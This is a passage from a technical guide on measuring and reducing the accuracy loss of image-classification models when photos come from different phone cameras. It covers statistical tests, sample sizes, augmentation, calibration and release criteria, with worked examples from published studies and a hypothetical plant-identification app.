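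The data consists of 22,576 photographs of 9,438 physical tests of 17 types from various manufacturers. The researchers used more than 20 phone models, from cheap to expensive, all with cameras of at least 12 megapixels. They photographed each test with two or three of these models, against light and dark backgrounds and under lamps ranging from very warm to cool. The app displays an outline for lining up the test and then crops the picture to the strip. At least two trained observers read each result, and a third settled disagreements.

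For the main evaluation, Bermejo-Peláez and colleagues left out one *type of test* at a time, trained on the other 16 and tested on 100 pictures of the missing type. They did this ten times for each type. The average AUROC was 0.953 for the first test line and 0.837 for the second, which only some types have and which is often very faint. When they added 50 pictures of the missing type to the training data, the averages rose to 0.994 and 0.941.

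The researchers compared phones in a separate analysis, which covered three types of COVID-19 test, each photographed with nine phones. They included only strips photographed with at least two phones, and only phones used on at least five of those strips. For each strip, they compared the model's accuracy on one phone's pictures with its average accuracy on the other phones' pictures. They resampled the strips 5,000 times to get confidence intervals, and ran a permutation test with 3,000 shuffles of the phone names within each strip.

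The p values were 0.71, 0.11 and 0.47, so none of the three types of test showed a significant difference among phones. Two phones, a Xiaomi Mi9T and a Motorola Moto E6 Play, had confidence intervals that excluded zero, each on only one type of test and each on a different one. Nine phones and three types give 27 intervals, and one or two of them should exclude zero by chance alone, so the researchers are right to treat these results with caution.

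This is encouraging evidence from real objects that a colour-dependent task can still work when the phone changes. The app's design may have helped, because it controls the framing and rescales each colour channel of the cropped picture to the same average and spread, which removes a uniform colour cast.

The finding of no difference across nine phones is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the phones did not all photograph the same strips and a phone could be included with only five. If two phones give different results on 10 per cent of strips, the standard error of their accuracy difference over five strips is about 14 percentage points. A phone tested on so few strips could be much less accurate than the rest without the comparison showing it.

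The other reason is that the researchers held out types of test rather than phones. When they tested the model on a new brand of COVID-19 test, its training data could still include pictures of other brands taken with the same phones. The study therefore showed that the model can adapt to an unfamiliar test, and found no sign that it works better on some phones in the collection than on others. It did not measure accuracy on a phone absent from training.

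### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

A high p value can mean that two phones perform alike, or that the team took too few pictures to tell. In the two-phone example, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap runs from −0.1 to 4.1 points, so the data is compatible both with no difference and with phone B being 4 points worse.

In an *equivalence test*, the team tries to rule out a gap large enough to matter. The team chooses a margin, say 3 points, and the phones count as equivalent only if the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap lies between −3 and +3. The interval is 90 per cent because the method combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5 per cent level. In the example, it runs from 0.2 to 3.8 points. The team has therefore not shown that the phones are equivalent within 3 points, and the usual two-sided test does not show that they differ either. With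 a margin of 5 points, the phones would count as equivalent.

A team has to set the margin before it sees the data, because a team that first sees a result of 3.8 points will be tempted to decide that 4 is acceptable. The margin should reflect how much harm an error does. Losing 3 points of accuracy may be tolerable in an app that names garden plants, but missing 3 more infections in every 100 may not be tolerable in a medical test. A medical team would probably want separate margins for missed cases and false alarms.

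Smaller margins require many more objects. If two phones are equally accurate but disagree on 12 per cent of objects, the team needs about 1,140 objects for an 80 per cent chance of showing equivalence within 3 percentage points, and about 10,300 for a margin of 1 point.

If the lateral flow researchers had set a margin of, say, 3 points, they could have sorted the nine phones into those that met it, those that missed it and those with too few strips to judge. This would have applied only to those nine phones, but it would have been more useful than three p values to a clinic choosing phones.

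### Phones limit the conclusion more than pictures do

The tests so far compare particular phones. To draw a conclusion about all the phones users own, a team has to treat the tested phones as a sample, and then the number of phones matters more than the number of pictures.

Suppose the model's accuracy varies between phones with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the team draws five phones at random. The standard error of their average accuracy is $4/\sqrt{5}$, or about 1.8 points, even if the team measures accuracy on each phone perfectly. With so few phones, the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 5 points either side of the average. If the five phones average 90 per cent, the average across the installed base could plausibly be anywhere from 85 to 95 per cent.

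The choice of objects adds some error too. If $k$ phones photograph the same $n$ objects, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between phones and $a$ is the average accuracy, a cautious estimate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

For an accuracy of 90 per cent and a spread of 4 points, this gives:

| Phones | Objects | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 2.0 points |
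| 5 | 10,000 | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

Photographing ten times as many objects barely helps, while using four times as many phones removes about a third of the error.

Ecologists have a similar problem with camera traps, which photograph passing animals automatically, because pictures from the same site share a background and often the same animals. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) computes confidence intervals for its species classifiers by resampling whole camera sites, or whole image sequences where the site is unknown, instead of single pictures. A phone team can likewise resample whole phones, but with only five phones, even this interval will be unreliable.

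Many teams care less about the average than about whether any common phone fails. Suppose that a phone passes if the model's accuracy on it is at least 85 per cent, and that every tested phone passes. If a share $f$ of the installed base would fail, the chance that $k$ random draws all pass is $(1-f)^k$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the largest share that could still fail, at 95 per cent confidence:

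$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Phones tested, all passing | Share of the installed base that could still fail |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

One failure among 20 phones raises the limit from 14 to about 22 per cent. These figures assume that the team drew the phones at random in proportion to ownership. They don't hold if the team tested the most common models or whatever phones were in the office. They are only a rough guide for a plan like the plant app's, which sets the number of phones in each group first. Even so, 12 phones without a failure can't show that the model works for nearly all users.

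The team needs to test enough phones to judge accuracy across the installed base, and to photograph enough objects with each phone to judge accuracy on that phone. If the model's true accuracy on a phone is 84 per cent, just below the limit, it still has more than a one-in-three chance of passing a test of 200 objects.

### Simulated corruptions and camera settings

Photographing 1,000 objects with 59 phones produces 59,000 pictures, or twice that if each shot is repeated. Altering existing pictures in software would be much less work. ImageNet-C, the best-known collection made this way, adds blur, noise, brightness changes and other damage to ImageNet pictures.

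There is some evidence that this works. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) took models trained to label each part of a street scene and compared their scores on artificially damaged pictures with their scores on real pictures of bad weather and poor light. The two were very strongly correlated, and the paper concludes that researchers don't need to photograph such conditions. But the correlation only shows that models that do better on one test tend to do better on the other. A team can't use it to predict how much accuracy its own model will lose, and the result may not hold for differences between phones, which the paper didn't test.

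Baek and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 with increasingly strong augmentation, then tested it on the artificially damaged images in ImageNet-C and the camera photos in ImageNet-ES. The two kinds of test gave conflicting results.

| Augmentation in training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| The same, plus basic colour changes | 51.7% | 50.4% |
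| The same, plus two stronger methods | 57.4% | 49.1% |

The stronger methods raised accuracy by 5.7 points on the simulated test, ImageNet-C, but lowered it by 1.3 points on the real photographs in ImageNet-ES. A team that relied on ImageNet-C would have thought the model was much better. However, this was only one network, and the loss was small. Another version of ResNet-50, trained with the same two methods on more pictures, scored 11 points higher on ImageNet-ES than the plain version, though the extra data may explain the gain.

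ImageNet-ES and its 2025 successor are closer to a phone test than ImageNet-C, because their photos were taken with a real lens and sensor. But every photo comes from the same Canon, with changes to the lighting and the camera's settings (ISO, shutter speed and aperture), so the collections contain no differences in colour filters or makers' image processing. Many of the settings are also more extreme than a phone would choose automatically, and the researchers left some photos out of training because nobody could recognise what was in them. The accuracy lost on these collections is therefore a poor estimate of the loss between phones. Baek and colleagues built the second collection mainly to test software that picks camera settings for a model.

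The same limit applies to *SNAP* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2025), which uses real objects. It contains 37,558 photos of 100 arrangements of everyday things, such as cups and keyboards, taken with one Canon DSLR at over 700 combinations of settings and lighting. Only two of 23 image classifiers matched their usual ImageNet accuracy on the full set. Most of the best classifiers matched it on well-exposed photos, so bad exposure explains much of their loss.

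*SNAP* also measures how often a model's results fluctuate across nearly identical photos of one scene, taken with different settings but the same overall exposure. It counts a set of photos as sensitive if the standard deviation of the results is larger than their mean. For answers scored as 0 or 1, this happens only when the model is right on fewer than half of the photos. A set with eight right answers and two wrong ones would not count as sensitive, but it would count as unstable by Cidon and colleagues' measure, so the two figures aren't comparable.

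Simulation is most useful before the team buys any phones. If a mild colour cast added in software changes many of the plant app's answers, real phones would probably expose the same fault, and the team can fix it first. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, because the software applies only the changes that somebody thought to include.

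## Reducing the loss in training and at capture

If a team finds in cross-device testing that its model performs poorly on a phone, it can change four things: the training pictures, the training method, the picture fed to the model, and what the app does during use. The team has the most control over its training pictures and the least over capture, because the phone maker and the user decide much of what happens there.

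Any remedy needs testing on phones that the team used for neither training nor tuning. If the team tries ten strengths of random colour change and keeps the one that does best on a Xiaomi, the Xiaomi's score overstates how well the remedy works on new phones, even if the training set contains no Xiaomi pictures. A team with 12 phones could train on pictures from six, tune with three and test on the last three, then rotate the phones through these roles. Few published experiments do all this.

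### Adding pictures from the phone that failed

The most direct remedy is to take pictures with the phone on which the model performs poorly and retrain on them. Ahmed and colleagues tried this with their cervical screening model, which had not labelled any Galaxy J8 image normal. They added J8 images to the original training set in steps and tested each retrained model on J8 images of the same 230 women. For every woman with precancer or cancer, they added two with a normal cervix and two with an indeterminate one, so 13 such cases means 65 women in total and 70 means 350.

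| Precancer cases added | Women added | All errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 65 | 65.7% | 7.8% |
| 21 | 105 | 51.3% | 4.4% |
| 23 | 115 | 39.1% | 7.4% |
| 28 | 140 | 55.2% | 6.0% |
| 41 | 205 | 37.8% | 8.7% |
| 50 | 250 | 39.1% | 11.3% |
| 60 | 300 | 33.9% | 6.5% |
| 65 | 325 | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| 70 | 350 | 27.8% | 6.0% |

A severe error is a normal cervix labelled as precancer or cancer, or the reverse. These errors hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from fewer mistakes involving the indeterminate class. The improvement was also uneven, as the model misclassified 39.1 per cent of the women after retraining with 23 precancer cases but 55.2 per cent with 28. The test women were the same each time, so the increase presumably comes from chance in training or from which women the researchers added. A team that retrains once and sees a good result should retrain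 again before trusting it.

The makeup of the test set makes the error rates hard to interpret. The J8 collection has 580 women, which equals the 350 in the largest addition plus the 230 in the test set. If no woman was in both, the test set must contain 64 normal, 17 indeterminate and 149 precancer or cancer cases. A program that labelled every woman "precancer" would be wrong about 81 of the 230, or 35.2 per cent, and only the models with 60 and 70 added cases had lower error rates. Such a program would be useless for screening, and the retrained models ranked the women far better than it could, with AUROCs that rose to a plateau of about 0.9.

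Some of that rise may reflect the link between country and diagnosis in the J8 collection, because the women added to the training data and the women in the test set came from the same clinics. But retraining needn't damage the model on its original cameras, since performance on 8,734 images from those cameras stayed strong however many J8 women Ahmed and colleagues added.

A model that classifies ordinary objects may need far fewer new pictures. When Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNetV2 on their Samsung photos alone, its instability between the Samsung and the iPhone was 7.22 per cent. Instability fell to 3.91 per cent when they also used the matching iPhone photo for every Samsung photo, and to 4.22 per cent with only ten iPhone photos per class, or 50 in all.

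The difference between 3.91 and 4.22 probably comes from a single object. All the instabilities in this experiment are multiples of about 0.3 per cent, which suggests a test set of about 332 objects. If so, the full iPhone set left 13 objects unstable, the ten photos per class left 14, and the Samsung photos alone left 24. A few new photos therefore seem clearly worth having, but the experiment is too small to show that ten per class are as good as hundreds. It also tested the model only on the iPhone that had supplied the photos, and it relied on a special training method.

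### Penalising answers that change with the picture

The method is *stability training*, which Cidon and colleagues adapted from earlier work on noise. Each training picture $x$ gets a partner $x'$ that shows the same thing slightly differently. The model's loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, then has two parts:

$$L(x,x') = L_0(x) + \alpha\,L_s(x,x')$$

$L_0$ is the ordinary loss for a wrong label, $L_s$ is a penalty for treating the two pictures differently, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how much the penalty counts. If $\alpha$ is too small, the penalty has no effect, but if it is too large, the model can satisfy the penalty by giving nearly the same answer for every picture.

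Cidon and colleagues tried two penalties. One is the distance between the two feature vectors, $\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert_2$. The other is the relative entropy between the two sets of class probabilities:

$$L_s = \sum_j P(y_j \mid x)\,\log\frac{P(y_j \mid x)}{P(y_j \mid x')}$$

If the model gives "bottle" 60 per cent and "bubble" 40 per cent on both pictures, this penalty is zero. If the model reverses the two figures on the partner picture, the penalty is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.08.

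The second image in each pair can be a real photo from another phone or an altered copy of the first, which doesn't require another phone. The researchers tried adding random pixel noise, and randomly changing the hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality to imitate a different phone's processing.

| Partner picture | Instability, feature distance | Instability, relative entropy |
|---|---|---|
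| Matching iPhone photo | 3.91% | 6.32% |
| One of ten iPhone photos per class | 4.22% | 5.72% |
| Imitation of another phone's processing | 5.12% | 4.52% |
| Random pixel noise | 5.12% | 4.82% |
| None | 7.22% | 6.62% |

The imitation reduced instability to 4.52 per cent without any new photographs, close to the best result with real iPhone photos. Plain pixel noise did nearly as well, though, with a gap that amounts to one object. The choice of penalty also mattered, since the real iPhone photos barely helped when the penalty was relative entropy.

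Cidon and colleagues report a 75 per cent overall reduction in instability. Much of that presumably comes from ordinary fine-tuning on the same five classes, because the models trained without any penalty already had instability of only 6.62 and 7.22 per cent. Adding the penalty reduced those figures by between a third and a half.

The runs in the last three rows of the table used no iPhone photos for training, so they come close to a test on a new phone. But the researchers chose $\alpha$ and the other settings by trying many combinations, and they don't say which phone's photos they used to compare them.

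### Random colour and tone

Kim and colleagues had found that white balance and tone mapping caused the largest losses, so their remedy, HeteroSwitch, alters exactly those two during training. It multiplies each colour channel by its own random number and raises the whole picture to a random power:

$$(R',G',B') = (r_1R,\;r_2G,\;r_3B), \qquad I' = I^{\gamma}, \qquad r_1,r_2,r_3,\gamma \sim U(1-d,\,1+d)$$

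$U$ means that every value in the range is equally likely, and $d$ sets the strength. With $d$ = 0.3, a grey pixel of (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) might become (0.60, 0.50, 0.40), and a dark pixel of 0.20 could fall between about 0.12 and 0.32. The model trains on many such versions of each picture, all with the same label, and learns to rely less on exact colour and brightness.

A $d$ of 0.2 would cover the earlier grey card example, in which the wrong phone's gains turned (0.50, 0.50, 0.50) into (0.58, 0.50, 0.41), a change of less than 20 per cent in any channel. A team with paired photos of a grey card can measure the range for its own phones.

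Too large a range of random gains destroys information that the model needs. For example, in an app that detects yellowing leaves, the ratio of red to green might be 0.6 in a healthy leaf and 0.8 in a yellow one (invented figures). With $d$ = 0.3, the gains can move a healthy leaf's ratio anywhere from 0.32 to 1.11, which extends well past 0.8. With $d$ = 0.05, healthy leaves stay between 0.54 and 0.66 and yellow ones between 0.72 and 0.88. The smaller range keeps the classes separate but prepares the model only for mild colour casts. No value of $d$ can keep them separate and also prepare the model for strong casts.

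HeteroSwitch also uses *weight averaging*. A network's weights change after every batch of training pictures, and the latest batch always pulls them somewhat its own way. Averaging the weights over many batches cancels part of this pull. The running average after batch $i$ is

$$\bar{W}_i = \frac{(i-1)\,\bar{W}_{i-1} + W_i}{i}$$

so a weight that takes the values 0.9, 1.3 and 1.1 ends up at 1.1. An older version of the method averages only once per pass through the data. In a software test on web pictures, Kim and colleagues found that averaging after every batch made a model more robust to colour and tone changes, while the older version made it less robust than no averaging at all.

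The last part of HeteroSwitch decides which phones use these random changes. In federated training, each phone compares the model's loss on its own pictures with a running average of recent losses. If the loss is lower than the average, the model already fits that kind of picture, so the phone adds the random changes. If the loss is higher, the phone trains on its pictures as they are, because they already add variety.

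| Training method | Accuracy on worst phone | Average accuracy | Variance across phones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.17% | 64.01% | 8.63 |
| Random colour and tone | 63.83% | 66.81% | 2.58 |
| The same, plus weight averaging | 64.50% | 66.29% | 2.74 |
| Both, only where the loss is low (HeteroSwitch) | 64.71% | 67.38% | 1.77 |

Random changes to colour and tone account for 2.66 of the 3.54 points gained on the worst phone. They take a few lines of code and don't depend on federated training, so a team that trains on its own computers can use them too. q-FedAvg, which gives more weight to phones with high losses, worked less well. It made results more equal across phones, but accuracy on the worst one fell to 59.38 per cent.

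Kim and colleagues present worst-phone accuracy as a measure of performance on unseen devices, but they don't plainly say whether they left the worst phone out of training. Their results suggest that they did. For the network SqueezeNet with standard training, accuracy is 8.75 per cent on the worst phone and 8.33 per cent on average. The worst can't exceed the average within one run, so the worst-phone and average columns must describe different runs. It is also unclear how they chose the strength of the random changes, and which phones' pictures they used to choose it.

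The gain also depends on the network. With ShuffleNet, another small network, HeteroSwitch raised worst-phone accuracy by less than half a percentage point and lowered the average from 67.09 to 64.76 per cent.

### Why the gain nearly vanished on real users' photos

On FLAIR, the collection of users' own photos from more than a thousand device types, HeteroSwitch barely raised average precision, from 47.72 to 47.80. The variance across device types fell from 265.79 to 249.02. If the variance is in squared percentage points, the standard deviation fell from 16.3 to 15.8 points.

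One likely reason is that the training photos already contained the variety that the random changes are meant to add. Photos from a thousand device types already include many kinds of white balance, so randomly varying it adds little. By the same argument, random changes should help a team with photos from two phones more than a team with photos from two hundred.

Another reason is that much of the variance in FLAIR may come from its uncontrolled subjects and rarely used devices, and changing colour or tone could not remove that part.

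The FLAIR results don't show which of these explanations is right. If the first is, the same augmentation should help a model trained on a handful of FLAIR's devices, which somebody could test without taking new photos. Until then, a team with few phones can reasonably hope for the 3.54-point improvement, but the figure isn't a reliable forecast for an app with users worldwide.

### Removing differences before the model

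A team can also try to make the pictures more alike. Nolte, Baumbach and colleagues (2025) did this in *Potentials and limitations in the application of Convolutional Neural Networks* for a model that identifies mosquitoes from photographs of their wings. Their software cuts the wing out of its background, turns it to a standard angle, converts the picture to greyscale, evens out the contrast in each small area, smooths away noise and resizes the result. During training, it also makes random changes to the pictures.

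To test this on a new device, the researchers used 3,027 images of four mosquito species. They photographed each mosquito both through a microscope camera and with an iPhone SE fitted with a macro lens, then trained on one device's images and tested on the other's.

| Training images | Test images | Accuracy lost, resizing only | Accuracy lost, full processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope | iPhone | 75.2 points | 7.8 points |
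| iPhone | Microscope | 62.4 points | 2.1 points |

With resizing only, accuracy on the new device was between 23 and 34 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four species. Full processing raised it to 90.0 per cent on the iPhone images and 94.5 per cent on the microscope images, without lowering accuracy on the familiar device.

The improvement can't be attributed to a single step. Nolte and colleagues added the steps in groups, and random changes alone produced only part of it. Their task was also unusually favourable. A mosquito's wing is almost flat and its vein pattern identifies the species, so the software can discard colour, background and angle without losing what the model needs. The same software would remove the information needed by a model that judges a rash by its redness. Nolte and colleagues expect that it would fail even on whole mosquitoes, because removing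 the background can remove the legs. Faulty processing also accounted for 26 of the 214 wing images that their main models misclassified.

Standardising the images worked poorly when the device predicted the label in the training data. In a second experiment, Nolte and colleagues trained models on microscope images of two species and iPhone images of the other two, then swapped the devices for the test. Without standardisation, the models misclassified every swapped image. With all the processing steps applied, they correctly classified 35.7 per cent of the iPhone images and 18.7 per cent of the microscope images, roughly what guessing would achieve. A team whose audit finds such a link has to collect images of the missing combinations of device and label.

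The wing study also includes a rare test on a device absent from both training and tuning. Nolte and colleagues photographed about 80 further wings with a Nikon camera on a Zeiss microscope. Balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across species) was 95.9 per cent, compared with 96.4 per cent for a familiar microscope. The new device resembled two of the three training devices, which were also microscopes. The iPhone test is less strict than it looks, because the researchers had chosen the model's settings using a larger collection that included iPhone images.

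### Guides, cards and controlled light

An app can get some of this standardisation from its users. It can show an outline on the screen to set the distance and angle, and reject pictures that are too dark or blurred with a warning. This costs little, although rejected pictures frustrate some users. A rising rate of rejected or abandoned pictures on one phone model is a sign that the guide doesn't suit it.

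A *colour card* in the scene helps with the phone's own processing. If a grey patch comes out with a colour cast, the app can rescale the channels until the patch is neutral. With several coloured patches, the app can fit a three-by-three matrix $\mathbf{M}$ that brings the photographed colours $\mathbf{c}_i$ as close as possible to the card's known colours $\mathbf{t}_i$:

$$\min_{\mathbf{M}} \sum_i \lVert \mathbf{M}\mathbf{c}_i - \mathbf{t}_i \rVert^2$$

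The correction is only approximate on a finished photo. The phone has already applied a tone curve, so gains that suit a mid-grey patch may not suit a dark leaf. Local tone mapping may also have adjusted the card and the leaf differently. If a colour channel has reached its maximum, nothing can recover its true value. Users also lose cards. A team would do best to reserve them for products that measure colour and already come in a box, such as a lateral flow test, where the maker can print the patches on the cassette.

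Keeping the lighting constant as well still doesn't make two phones give the same results, as Olivares and colleagues found when they moved from the Samsung to the Huawei in their test of cloudy water. Part of the error came from a software fault that any team could have. A phone may store a picture sideways and record the correct orientation in the Exif metadata. The researchers' program ignored that tag, so the Huawei pictures entered the model rotated by 90 degrees relative to the Samsung ones. Correcting the rotation reduced the average error from 6.98 to 6.46 NTU, the easiest improvement of that size in the study, though most of the error remained.

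Cropping the picture to the area around the target raised the average error on the Huawei from 6.9 to 10.0 NTU, but made little difference on the Samsung. The researchers suggest that the full picture may contain cues about the lighting and the box that help the model stay accurate when the camera changes, though they didn't test this. A team can't assume that removing seemingly irrelevant surroundings helps, even if it does no harm on the original phone.

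### Correcting a phone's readings afterwards

If a phone's errors follow a pattern, the team can leave the model alone and correct its output. Olivares and colleagues tried this for the Huawei, with a straight line fitted on a logarithmic scale. For a model reading $\hat{y}$, the corrected value $\hat{y}_{\text{cal}}$ satisfies

$$\log(1+\hat{y}_{\text{cal}}) = a + b\,\log(1+\hat{y})$$

Finding $a$ and $b$ requires some samples with known values. The researchers fitted the line on four fifths of the samples and applied it to the remaining fifth, in rotation, so that no sample's true value influenced its own correction.

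| Cloudiness | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| All samples | 6.94 NTU | 3.32 NTU |
| 1 to 5 NTU | 0.45 NTU | 0.68 NTU |
| 5 to 10 NTU | 0.70 NTU | 2.56 NTU |

The overall error halved, but the error for fairly clear water rose, and between 5 and 10 NTU it more than tripled. This can happen because the same line corrects the whole range, and the largest errors in cloudy water determine its slope. As a made-up example, suppose $a$ = 0 and $b$ = 1.2. A reading of 20 with a true value of 38 would be corrected to 37.6, but a reading of 6 that was already right would become 9.3.

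This matters because people care most about fairly clear water. The warning threshold was 5 NTU. Among the 52 samples below 10 NTU, the uncorrected Huawei readings missed two that should have triggered a warning and raised one false alarm. After the correction, the readings missed none and raised three false alarms. For a safety check, avoiding two misses may justify two more false alarms, but nobody had chosen that balance, and the counts are tiny.

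Olivares and colleagues call the calibration exploratory. They chose the form of the correction after looking at the Huawei's errors, and they tested it on the same handset. To validate it properly, they would need to fix the formula first, fit it on one set of samples and test it on new ones, preferably with a second Huawei of the same model. Even a successful result would apply only to that phone model, so they would have to repeat the measurements for every other one, and perhaps after a software update.

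### One converter or one per camera

An app can start from raw files and do its own processing instead of repairing finished photos. The laboratory studies suggest that using the same converter for all phones helps a little, while skipping the processing hurts a lot.

The white-balance gains and colour matrix must still suit each sensor, because sensors record colours differently. Once these are applied, every picture can go through the same tone curve, noise reduction and sharpening. A single phone may need more than one set of gains and more than one matrix, since Zhao and colleagues found different raw values from the wide and telephoto cameras of one Galaxy S25 Ultra.

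Some researchers replace the chain of steps with a learned ISP. Schwartz and colleagues (2018), cited by Cidon and colleagues, trained one network to turn raw data directly into finished pictures. Such a network learns the raw values of particular cameras, so it may well need retraining for a new camera. Afifi, Wang and colleagues (2026) described a modular pipeline that keeps the colour conversion separate from the tone curve. This looks more practical for a team with many phones, because a new sensor would require new calibration but no changes to the later stages.

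A learned ISP that produces better-looking pictures may not help a classifier. Cidon and colleagues mention a 2015 study by Liu and colleagues that found no correlation between the perceived quality of a picture and a network's accuracy on it. A team that wants to use a learned ISP therefore has to run its own cross-device test of the classifier's accuracy on the ISP's pictures.

The practical obstacle to using raw files is that many phones, including three of the five that Cidon and colleagues used, don't offer them. An app that uses raw files on some phones and finished photos on others adds a new difference between the phones, and would need training pictures of both kinds.

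### Choosing the camera settings for the model

Automatic exposure aims at a picture that looks right to people. Baek and colleagues built a system called Lens that chooses the settings by the model's own output. It photographs the scene with several combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, runs the model on each picture, and keeps the setting with the highest confidence:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p \in \mathbf{P}}\;\max_{c}\;P(c \mid x_p)$$

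Here $x_p$ is the picture taken with setting $p$, and $P(c \mid x_p)$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. The system needs no labels and no retraining. These are the average accuracies for the 12 classifiers on the screen and print collections described earlier:

| Choice of settings | Screen | Print |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| Best single setting for every scene and model | 73.4% | 58.3% |
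| Lens, choosing among 27 settings | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each scene and model | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens scored more than 25 points higher than automatic exposure on both collections, but on the prints, one well-chosen fixed setting did almost as well. The comparison is a little unfair to Lens, because the researchers needed the correct labels to find that setting. Still, a team that controls the lighting, as in a box or booth, should try a few fixed settings before building anything more complex.

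Taking all 27 pictures took 2.41 seconds, which is a long time to hold a phone still. Keeping only the 18 fastest settings cut this to 0.16 seconds. This did not reduce accuracy on the screen collection, but on the prints one small network's accuracy fell from 39.6 to 31.4 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent with automatic exposure.

Lens fails when the model is confident and wrong, and Baek and colleagues name overconfidence as its main weakness. Cidon and colleagues found that confidence barely differed between right and wrong answers on their unstable pictures, which is another reason to doubt the method. Lens may work mainly by rejecting badly over- or underexposed pictures, and phones that merge several exposures produce fewer of those.

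The experiment didn't include any phones, and most phones have a fixed aperture, so an app could vary only ISO and shutter speed. Some Android phones don't let an app set even those. Baek and colleagues expect that the approach would also help vision-language models, since the encoders they tested resemble the ones inside such models, but they measured it only on classifiers.

### Adapting the model while people use it

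*Test-time adaptation* changes the model instead of the camera, using the unlabelled pictures that arrive after release. The simplest methods work on batch normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales each internal signal $z$:

$$z' = g\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + b$$

The mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ normally come from the training pictures, $g$ and $b$ are learned, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If a new phone makes every signal a bit stronger, the stored mean is wrong for that phone. Adaptation recalculates the mean and variance from a batch of the new phone's pictures. The TENT method also adjusts $g$ and $b$ to make the model's predictions more confident.

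Baek and colleagues compared three such methods with the unadapted model on pictures taken with automatic exposure. For ResNet-18, a small standard network, the methods lowered accuracy on the screen collection from 39.2 per cent to between 30.7 and 34.2 per cent, but raised it on the prints from 13.1 per cent to between 15.8 and 20.0 per cent. With EfficientNet-B0, none of the three was more accurate than the unadapted model on either collection.

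These methods are hard to use in an app on one person's phone. Pictures arrive one at a time, and ten in a row may show the same sunflower. The recalculated mean then reflects the sunflower as much as the phone, and correcting for it removes information the model needs. A server could calculate better averages from the pictures of thousands of people with the same phone, but the team would have to upload its users' photos.

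Other measures change neither the camera nor the model's weights. Nolte and colleagues' web service alters each uploaded picture in four random ways and averages the model's answers. They left this step out of their tests, so its benefit is unmeasured. An app can also show several answers instead of one. When Cidon and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right label was among the model's top three, accuracy rose and instability fell, each by about 30 per cent. A list of three may suit a gardener identifying a plant, but not a patient, who can't choose among three diagnoses.

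### What to try first on the plant app

| Remedy | Cost | Sign of failure | Test on a phone absent from training and tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pictures from the weak phone | Photography, labels and retraining for each phone | Results swing between retrainings, or older phones get worse | No |
| Stability training | Longer training and a search for $\alpha$ | Answers agree more but accuracy falls | One phone absent from training; tuning unclear |
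| Random colour and tone | A few lines of code | Classes that differ in colour get mixed up | Probably absent from training; tuning unclear |
| Standardising the picture | Development time, sometimes a card or a box | Processing removes part of the object | One microscope camera, no phone |
| Correcting the readings | Reference samples for each phone | Errors grow in part of the range | No |
| Choosing camera settings | Several shots per picture | Confident wrong answers | No phones tested |
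| Test-time adaptation | Batches of users' pictures | Accuracy drops below the unadapted model | No phones tested |

The audit of the plant app's training pictures found 60 from recent cheap Androids and none from older ones. The team should first check, at no cost, that every phone uses the same decoder and resizing method and orients pictures correctly. It can then retrain with mild random changes to colour and tone, and repeat the cross-device test before paying for any new photographs.

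If the model still performs poorly on pictures from cheap Android phones, the team needs to collect training pictures with them. Taking ten pictures of each of ten plants with each of four cheap phones would give 400 pictures and take a few days. The team should photograph every plant with every phone, so that the model doesn't learn to associate a particular phone with a particular plant.

The team can then no longer use those four phones as unseen test phones. It has to buy other phone models from the same groups and test on those to get some indication of the vision model's accuracy on cheap Androids it doesn't own.

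## Deciding on release and watching new phones

Suppose the plant app's team has retrained its model, bought new phones to replace the test phones it used for training, and repeated the cross-device test. The table below combines invented accuracies with the plan's shares of photographs for two countries.

| Group | Share of photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Recent iPhone | 20.0% | 92% |
| Older iPhone | 14.0% | 90% |
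| Recent high-end Android | 11.0% | 91% |
| Recent mid-range Android, chip maker X | 15.2% | 89% |
| Recent mid-range Android, chip maker Y | 12.8% | 87% |
| Recent cheap Android | 13.0% | 81% |
| Older high-end or mid-range Android | 8.2% | 86% |
| Older cheap Android | 5.8% | 72% |
| **All, weighted by share** | **100%** | **87.4%** |

If the team released the app based on the 87.4 per cent, owners of older cheap Androids would get a wrong answer more than a quarter of the time. To prevent this, the team needs rules about individual phones and should write them down before the test, as with an equivalence margin.

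### A minimum accuracy and a permitted gap

The rules need two limits: a minimum for worst-device accuracy, $A_{\min}$, and a maximum gap between phone groups, $\Delta$. The model passes if

$$\min_d L_d \ge A_{\min} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_g \bar{A}_g - \min_g \bar{A}_g \le \Delta$$

where $\bar{A}_g$ is the average accuracy in group $g$. To allow for chance, the first condition uses a lower confidence limit for each phone instead of the measured accuracy $a_d$. With $n$ test objects, the one-sided 95 per cent limit is roughly

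$$L_d = a_d - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{a_d(1-a_d)}{n}}$$

For example, if the model is right on 78 per cent of 1,000 objects, the lower limit is 75.8 per cent, which is above a required minimum of 75 per cent. With the same accuracy on only 100 objects, the lower limit is 71.2 per cent. That is below the minimum, but the team should take more photographs before it rejects the phone.

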